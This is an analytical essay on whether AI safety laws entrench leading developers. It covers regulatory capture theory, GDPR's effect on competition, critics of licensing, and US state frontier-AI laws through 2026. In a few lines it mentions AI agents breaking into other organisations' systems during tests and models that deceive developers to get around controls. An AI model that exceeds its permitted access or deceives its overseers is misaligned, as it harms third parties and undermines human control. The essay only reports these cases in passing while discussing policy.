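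These votes support the claim that public demand shapes law, but only for what voters demanded, which was limits on buildings near their homes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than industry spending from now on. That fear could help pass a national AI law. It will have less effect on the clauses about how developers test their models and what they report, because few voters will read them.

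## How can safety rules favour established firms?

Companies have good reason to read the details of an AI law that applies to them, even if voters don't. Economists have long studied how firms gain from rules that get little public attention. Some firms lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Others gain without lobbying, because a rule that costs every company the same amount is a heavier burden for small ones.

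### Why an industry might want rules

In 1971 most economists thought governments regulated industries to protect the public. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article is now closely identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase.

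Stigler argued that an industry gains more when the government keeps new firms out than when it pays a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. Only the state can keep firms out by law. The American airline regulator, created in 1938, had not allowed any new major airline by the time he wrote. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight.

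He then explained why voters put up with this. Limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners had a great deal at stake. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group of producers can organise more easily than millions of consumers. Culpepper's account of quiet politics relies on a similar imbalance.

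A rule can protect both the public and an industry. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which helped preserve the roads. Railways also wanted these limits, because trucks were taking their business. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck served did not affect how much it damaged the road. Across the country, Stigler found stricter limits where railways had more to lose, and looser ones where the roads were better or more farmers owned trucks.

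His other evidence was weaker. He expected occupations with more members, or more members in large cities, to get licensing laws earlier. He tested this on 11 occupations, including barbers and dentists. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". A later assessment in ProMarket concludes that he claimed too much.

Stigler also thought that smaller firms sometimes gain more from regulation than the largest ones. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. If AI regulation follows this pattern, existing small developers may win generous exemptions, while companies not yet founded would lose out because they have no lobbyists.

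### Bootleggers and Baptists

Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI safety campaigners to Baptists draws on the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the American government in 1976. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives sometimes worried he would get rid of expensive rules.

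He explained this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition for a day. Regulators liked the laws too, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and leaves little room for mistakes. An agency that gives every AI developer the same test for this reason may burden small developers, even if it doesn't want to help large ones.

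In Yandle's story, both the Baptists and the bootleggers get what they want, because the bars do close. Andreessen (2023) retold the story about Prohibition in *Why AI Will Save the World*, and in his version the bootleggers won and the Baptists were disappointed. A rule could make OpenAI richer and its models safer, as in Yandle's version, or only make OpenAI richer, as in Andreessen's. We can't tell which will happen just from a company's support for the rule.

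### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a large firm can profit by making its rivals' products more expensive to supply. The rivals then sell less and the market price rises, so the firm gains immediately, even if no rival goes out of business. Trying to drive competitors out by selling below cost is more expensive, because the firm loses money on every sale and has to hope that it can charge more later. One of the paper's examples of raising rivals' costs is a compulsory product standard that the leading firm already meets and its rivals do not.

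The leader may have to pay for the rule too. In their model, it still gains if

increase in its own average cost < increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × r)).

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and s is the leader's market share. The letters d and r are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by d% and rivals increase their output by r%.

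Suppose the leader has 60% of the market, d is 0.5 and r is 2. The divisor is then 1 + 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 2), or 1.625, so a rule that costs rivals $10 a unit benefits the leader if it costs the leader less than about $6.15 a unit. If buyers are more sensitive to price and d is 2, the limit falls to about $2.86. The leader therefore has less reason to want the rule when its customers would readily give up the product.

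Economists' models of how firms gain from raising rivals' costs traditionally concentrated on costs that vary with output, according to Hviid and Olczak in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. AI safety duties often impose fixed costs instead, because testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Fixed costs do not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, but they can still help the leading firm if some small firms close and others never start.

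There was little firm evidence in the 1980s that companies had obtained safety or environmental rules mainly to hurt rivals. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) acknowledged this in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* and suggested testing whether a rule could plausibly raise both rivals' costs and its supporters' profits. If it could not, a desire for those profits cannot explain the rule. Even if it could, the motive remains uncertain because the rule may also benefit consumers.

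### A rule that costs $5 million a year

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for outside testing, security and reports, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for firms whose revenue is below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
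| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm's compliance cost as a share of revenue is 1,000 times the largest firm's. A company that must spend a quarter of its revenue on compliance will probably struggle to survive, while the cost will hardly affect the largest firm.

With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing, which gives it an advantage over the other two. The firm that has just reached $500 million now bears the heaviest relative burden, paying 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. It may also be the giant's most serious challenger.

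A sudden threshold can also discourage growth. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue gains $2 million in sales but takes on $5 million in costs. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in extra sales to recover those costs. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as a firm grows.

Revenue is also an unreliable measure of what an AI developer is building, since a new laboratory may train a powerful model before it sells anything. Lawmakers can base the threshold on computing power or capability instead, but then a single large model could expose a laboratory with $20 million in revenue to the full 25% burden.

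### Licences, lawsuits and open models

A licence can be a higher barrier than a fixed cost, because a company that fails to get one cannot legally build or sell its product. Even if it is approved, a challenger that spends $10 million a month and waits six months for the decision will have spent $60 million before earning anything from the new model. An established firm can keep selling its existing models while it waits.

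The effect of liability is harder to predict. A large company can pay lawyers for years, while a small one may go bankrupt after losing a single case. But the cost of liability depends partly on how much harm a product does, so a careful firm with few users should face few claims. A firm with only $2 million can't lose more than that, even if a court awards $100 million against it, so it may have less to fear than a rich competitor. Senator Hawley's proposal to let injured people sue could therefore favour either large or small firms.

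Restrictions on open models can protect the largest companies more directly. Suppose a law requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply easily, but the developer of an open model can't. Start-ups that build products on open models would lose a cheap alternative to the largest companies' services. Careful drafting can't completely solve this problem, because anyone can keep a copy of an open model, which makes it useful to competitors but also worries safety researchers.

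Standards can favour the firms whose experts help write them. Yandle's example is a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in England to match the dimensions used in London, so only weavers outside London had to change. Many of the people who know how to test the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them. They may sincerely recommend their employers' methods and still produce a standard that is expensive for competitors to meet. A standard that sets the result a company must achieve, and lets it choose the method, reduces this advantage.

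### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers evidence of how a broad technology law affects competition. Since May 2018 it has governed how companies use personal data about people in the EU. It applies to both small and large businesses, though it exempts some smaller organisations from certain record-keeping duties.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers than the small ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because companies owned by Google and Facebook gained market share.

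A market leader can gain share this way even while losing customers. If it supplies 60 websites and its rival supplies 40, it has 60% of the market. If the leader then loses 5 and the rival loses 10, the leader supplies 55 of the remaining 85, or about 65%.

The study supports the idea that privacy rules can favour large firms, but the changes across the market had disappeared by the end of 2018. The effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely.

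The effect on new products seems to have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) analysed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones entering in the following quarters. They also estimate that it reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, but this figure depends on a model of how people choose apps and does not count the value of better privacy. If some of the missing apps misused personal data, their disappearance was partly what the law was meant to achieve.

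These results are only a rough guide to AI safety rules. The GDPR covers very many ordinary businesses, while a rule for the most capable AI models might cover only a few developers. A threshold could exempt most small firms, which the GDPR did not exempt. But the privacy studies show that a law can affect competition even without a licensing board to decide who may enter the market.

### The case against licensing AI

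At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman suggested licences for AI models above a certain level of capability, and critics quickly connected the idea to his company's market position. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, objected that the cost of compliance would weaken competition and that China would catch up. The idea still came up at another Senate hearing that July, where, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, a speaker listed licences for high-risk AI development among possible rules, along with testing by independent third parties.

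Altman had warned against burdening small companies, and his capability threshold for licensing would have exempted most of them. But to compete with the leading companies, a start-up would have had to build a similarly capable model, and so would have needed a licence.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made a version of this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that proposed safety standards for advanced models and ways to enforce them, including licences. He noted that many of its writers had connections to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors.

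Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a pen that can't be used to write a blackmail note. A government that insists on safe models will therefore let the public use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while the developer's staff keep access to the full model. They can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so the developer's lead grows. Other people will then try to steal the full model, or pay to train their own, which Howard thought in 2023 would cost about $100 million. A licensing board would decide who could do this legally, which could make the board the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for capture.

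Howard fears concentrated power more than high prices. Six weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a technology's greatest risks come from the people who control it. Howard therefore wants rules for risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, and checks before companies connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard's weakest claim is that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests. Howard could reply that testing an agent that has tools and can reach other computers already counts as using it. Rules about use would then have to cover what companies do inside their own laboratories, so they would be much closer to the rules he opposes.

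In June, between the Senate hearing and Howard's reply, Andreessen warned of a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors". He cited as evidence the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. He said that reformers had wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the same banks are now much larger.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives this some support, since the economist Sam Peltzman also thinks the cost of the law led many smaller banks to leave the market. But the fact that the largest banks grew doesn't show that the law caused their growth, or that the financial system became no safer. Andreessen also accepts that bootleggers can exploit Baptists who are right. So even if his warning about capture is correct, it gives no reason to think the danger from AI is imaginary. He argues for that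 separately, on the grounds that AI is not alive and has no goals.

On 6 December, Andrew Ng told senators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source software, and were encouraging fear to get licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also objected to judging a model's danger by the computing power used to build it. He argued that a 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower one can both run machinery in a weapons laboratory, so governments should regulate weapons rather than motors. The comparison is imperfect, because a larger AI model may be able to do things that a smaller one can't.

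None of the three opposed all rules for AI. Andreessen came closest, but he regarded AI as a computer program that people own and control, like any other program. Ng wanted the government to regulate medical devices and self-driving cars that use AI, and to demand more transparency from companies whose products reach many people. He pointed out that a service with 100 million users can do more harm than one with 100 users, and can better afford to comply with complicated rules.

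### Replies to the critics

A rule can help large firms and still do more good than harm. Peltzman's other example is the requirement that companies prove new medicines safe and effective. Large drug companies can bear the cost far better than small innovators, yet the rule may still improve people's health overall. To judge an AI rule the same way, we would need to compare the harm it prevents with the competition it removes.

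The result depends heavily on how likely we think a disaster is. Ng offered senators a hypothetical estimate that AI has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing human extinction within 100 years. He multiplied a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue by a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it and a 1% chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 lives. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and a rule that removed only a hundredth of the danger would save 800,000 lives on average. People who accept Ng's figure and people who accept 1% can therefore agree about how a rule affects competition but disagree about whether to pass it.

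Howard would object that this comparison leaves out the danger of concentrated power. If a few companies control an extremely capable technology, they could abuse it or fail to protect it from thieves. Licensing might then reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another. This is a stronger objection than the complaint about business costs, because even people who take existential risk seriously have to answer it.

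Thresholds can address part of the complaint about costs. The $5 million rule with an exemption favours small firms over large ones, and Ng's proposal to link duties to a product's reach would do the same. A threshold works less well when the danger comes from what a model can do, because a company with little revenue could still build a model that helps criminals attack computer systems.

The lack of rules can also entrench large companies. Howard himself points out that Google has more data than anyone else, makes its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. When people use its AI products, it collects more data, which it can use to improve those products and attract more people. A start-up may lose to such a company even if there are no safety rules or licensing board.

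Large companies can also raise their rivals' costs without the help of regulation. Salop and Scheffman discuss firms that sign exclusive deals with distributors or bid up the price of supplies that rivals need. In AI, a leading developer might reserve so many chips in advance that smaller developers have to pay more or wait. Abolishing safety rules would not prevent this, though competition law might. To measure how much a safety rule entrenches the leaders, we have to compare it with what would happen without the rule, when small firms might struggle anyway.

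Governments can also reduce what a rule costs firms without exempting any of them. If a public laboratory ran the required tests for free, the firm with $20 million in revenue would pay only for the security and reports that make up the rest of the $5 million. Taxpayers would pay for the tests, and a dangerous model would still have to pass them, whatever the size of the company that built it.

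## Have AI laws so far favoured the largest developers?

Several American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but the main duties apply only to large companies, so these laws are poor examples of the barriers to entry that Andreessen and Ng warned about. The largest developers have still influenced the laws, mostly towards lighter duties and smaller fines.

### Strict rules, weak rules or none

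Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too lenient. A leading company might want an expensive licence that it can afford and its challengers can't, or it might persuade lawmakers to drop a duty that would cost it money. Both would put the company's interests ahead of the public's, but they call for different lobbying. A company that wants the licence is likely to support strict bills early and resist exemptions for small firms, while one that wants lighter rules is likely to oppose strict bills, ask for smaller fines, and perhaps back a mild bill to prevent a tougher one.

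People who study AI policy seem to worry more that rules will be too light. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and found them mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of information.

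These impressions come from a small group and can't show how often such influence succeeds. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, later reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of the committee drafting technical standards for the European Union's AI law came from companies or consultancies. But companies employ many of the people who understand AI systems, so the membership alone doesn't show that the standards are too weak or too strict.

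### Europe's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Companies that sell AI for high-risk uses such as hiring, including small companies, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

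The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. One with revenue of €20 million could owe up to €15 million, or 75% of its revenue. Fines have to be proportionate, so the smaller company would probably never pay that much, but its maximum fine is 25 times as large a share of revenue as the larger company's.

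The Act is thus closer than the American laws to the kind that could burden small firms, but TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI, the market leader, had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Later that year the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace binding duties for such models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European challengers such as Mistral. The final Act kept the binding duties, but developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

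In July 2025, executives from European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses. Duties for uses such as hiring will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028. The delay helps both small and large companies that sell hiring software, so it is better evidence of industry's general influence than of an advantage for the largest developers.

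### California's two attempts

The California legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so the maximum penalty for any covered model would have been more than $10 million.

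OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's investment firm and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. Lawmakers had by then dropped a proposed state agency for advanced models and asked developers for "reasonable care", a weaker standard than the original "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The leading developers had a good opportunity to support an expensive rule that could have kept challengers out, but most of them opposed it.

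Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, which was the outcome the largest developers wanted. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill because it set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether anyone would use the system in a high-risk environment. His objection resembles Ng's argument that governments should regulate weapons rather than motors.

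A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report some critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. It does not require outside audits or the ability to fully shut down a model, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

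Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on a California safety bill, apparently this one, and that OpenAI offered support only once it was fairly clear that the bill would pass. A company gives up little by supporting a bill that will pass anyway, so such support is weak evidence of what the company wanted.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

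Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, an investor advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic mainly for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

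Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the following week. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for his company, and that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard.

The exemption is strong evidence against the charge that SB 53 was designed to crush start-ups, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic gains from the law, because the law could also raise costs for its large competitors. If Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and a competitor doesn't, the competitor has more to change. Sacks's claim about the cause of the "frenzy" is difficult to believe, because one company is unlikely to be behind most of the state AI bills in 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA),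 a trade group that lobbies against many state AI laws, counted 1,134 bills that year, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Both men had interests to defend, since Sacks had invested in technology companies and Amodei runs one that these laws regulate. Those interests don't determine whether the law is good.

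### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was weakened considerably before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final version and asked for a national law.

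New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this change to industry influence. The governor may have had other reasons, such as wanting to match California's rules. But the changes all reduced large developers' obligations or potential fines, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million did not help start-ups that were already exempt.

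### The three Illinois bills

The clearest evidence of what individual companies wanted comes from Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic were backing different bills in April 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which Munis (2026) described in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The bill would have protected developers from liability if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in property damage, provided they had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

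Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't affect whether it is liable for highly dangerous activities. Such a liability shield is also worth most to the richest companies, which have the most to lose in court.

The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3444 also treated a developer with a similar safety protocol as meeting the safety-plan requirement if it agreed to follow the EU's code-of-practice rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A company already working with those authorities would not have had to duplicate its paperwork.

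Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261. SB 3261 required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It also stated that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". Start-ups therefore had some reason to doubt that their exemption would last.

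Instead of either of these, legislators passed SB 315, which both companies supported. The bill moved quickly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the sponsor filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026, the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting any companies that control it or that it controls. A large company therefore can't avoid the rules by giving its AI work to a small subsidiary, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue can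 train a very powerful model and remain exempt from most of the rules.

The Act imposes much heavier duties on large frontier developers than on those below the revenue threshold. The smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must do all of this, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The Act's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

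A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Large developers must also share the state's cost of running the law. The Act doesn't specify how to divide this cost, but equal shares would take the largest percentage of revenue from a company that has just crossed the threshold, as in the earlier example of a $5 million rule. That company also has only 90 days to arrange an audit.

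| | Who faces the main duties | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Not required | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Required | 10% of the cost of training computing power |
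| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Not required | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Not required | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Required from 2028 | $1 million |

Some duties grew stricter from one state to the next. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also added an audit by someone who has no financial interest in the developer and whose payment can't depend on the result. But the audit checks whether the developer has published a proper framework and followed it. The developer decides what the framework contains, including the level of capability at which it will treat a model as dangerous. An auditor could therefore give a good report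 to a developer that set lax standards and met them.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. An incident generally counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the Act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. On a plain reading, the AI break-ins of July 2026 would not have counted. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. A developer might have had to report the break-ins under that clause, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

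The law firm Akerman called SB 315 "intentionally modest", which helps to explain why nobody in the House voted against it. According to Governing, Anthropic said the bill turns safety practices that "leading labs already follow voluntarily" into a baseline, which suggests that compliance will be easy for those labs. This fits Salop and Scheffman's example of a compulsory product standard, except that in Illinois the rivals who must catch up all have revenue above $500 million.

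The American Innovators Network, which represents AI start-ups and entrepreneurs, still urged legislators to rethink the bill, SCETV reported. Its members may hope to pass $500 million one day, or fear that lawmakers will lower the threshold. They may also be unsure whether the law covers them. The Act counts the calculations used for a model's original training and for later modifications, so a start-up that adapts a very large open model might need a lawyer to work out whether it has become a frontier developer.

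### Who may audit an AI company

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills regulating auditors of AI companies, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to check whether AI companies' internal controls comply with California law. They must keep their reports for at least ten years and can't assess their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with a state credential.

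Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that under one of them an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm. This could favour companies that can easily afford one. A small developer that was just as careful might have no auditor's report to use in its defence if it were sued. How much that matters depends on what audits cost and how courts treat them, and neither is known yet.

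The rules on independence should make it harder for developers to choose friendly auditors. An auditor may not assign someone to review work they were responsible for at the company within the previous 12 months. Many experts in testing advanced models work for the companies that build them, so this rule could leave too few qualified auditors at first and push up their fees. Higher fees would be a greater burden on small developers that chose to be audited.

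OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them and warned that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom went further and ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside the leading AI companies and developing a "kill switch" verified by the government.

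### One national law or many state laws

Large companies that operate nationwide usually prefer one law to fifty. Congress could give them a single law by pre-empting state laws, and how much that helped them would depend on which state laws survived. For example, Congress could require developers to publish safety frameworks but not to have audits. If the national law barred stricter state rules, it would cancel the Illinois audit requirement. If it set only a minimum, Illinois could keep its requirement, and states with weaker rules would have to meet the national standard.

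The industry's first major attempt at pre-emption failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The order did not cancel any state laws, and the privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no power to do so (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

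Lawsuits can help change a law even without a court ruling, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge had decided the cases. EPIC said the new version removed many important requirements for safety and testing. Colorado's governor and legislators had their own doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

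In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

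Trade groups say that differing state laws hurt small companies most. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, warned at a panel in Washington on 1 December that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for small businesses and make some services withdraw from certain states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is plausible for broad laws such as Connecticut's, which CCIA also opposed, but less so for laws on frontier models, which exempt small companies from most duties.

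The frontier laws are also very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have effectively created a national standard. A developer that can pass an Illinois audit will have done much of the work needed to comply with the other two laws, so replacing all three with one law may bring only modest savings.

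CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, and it measures benefits to the Treasury rather than to small firms.

On the day Newsom signed the auditing bills, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. It already preferred national rules in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that the federal government should regulate such risks. Mandatory rules would burden OpenAI somewhat. But rules based on capability could also cover a laboratory with hardly any revenue if its model was powerful enough, something the state laws mostly avoid. And if a mild national law overrode stricter state ones, OpenAI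 could end up with lighter duties than it has now.

Since the November elections, Congress has been moving towards a federal minimum standard that states can exceed. Trahan published an outline on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would also require companies to disclose and audit cases where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. PYMNTS reported that the National Governors Association wants a compromise in which Washington handles national and international risks and states regulate how people use AI in areas they already oversee.

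Democrats will have a majority in the House from January and 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Trump could also veto a bill. The companies most opposed to the floor therefore still have a good chance of stopping it, but they would then have to comply with the state laws.

### Voluntary promises at the White House

Two federal arrangements in 2026 imposed no legal duties, but they gave the largest companies a say in how the government would examine their models. In early August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and the companies agreed to it. The administration did not publish the rules, so the public and much of the industry couldn't see which models the review covered (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller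 AI labs aren’t happy*).

Nolan's sources said a developer could give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Open models appeared to fall outside the framework. This could help their developers, who would face no review, or hurt them if customers came to prefer models that looked "government-approved". Smaller laboratories feared the second outcome, though no one has shown that customers switched. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

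Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, invite an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of fixing problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and leaves open what the auditors should test.

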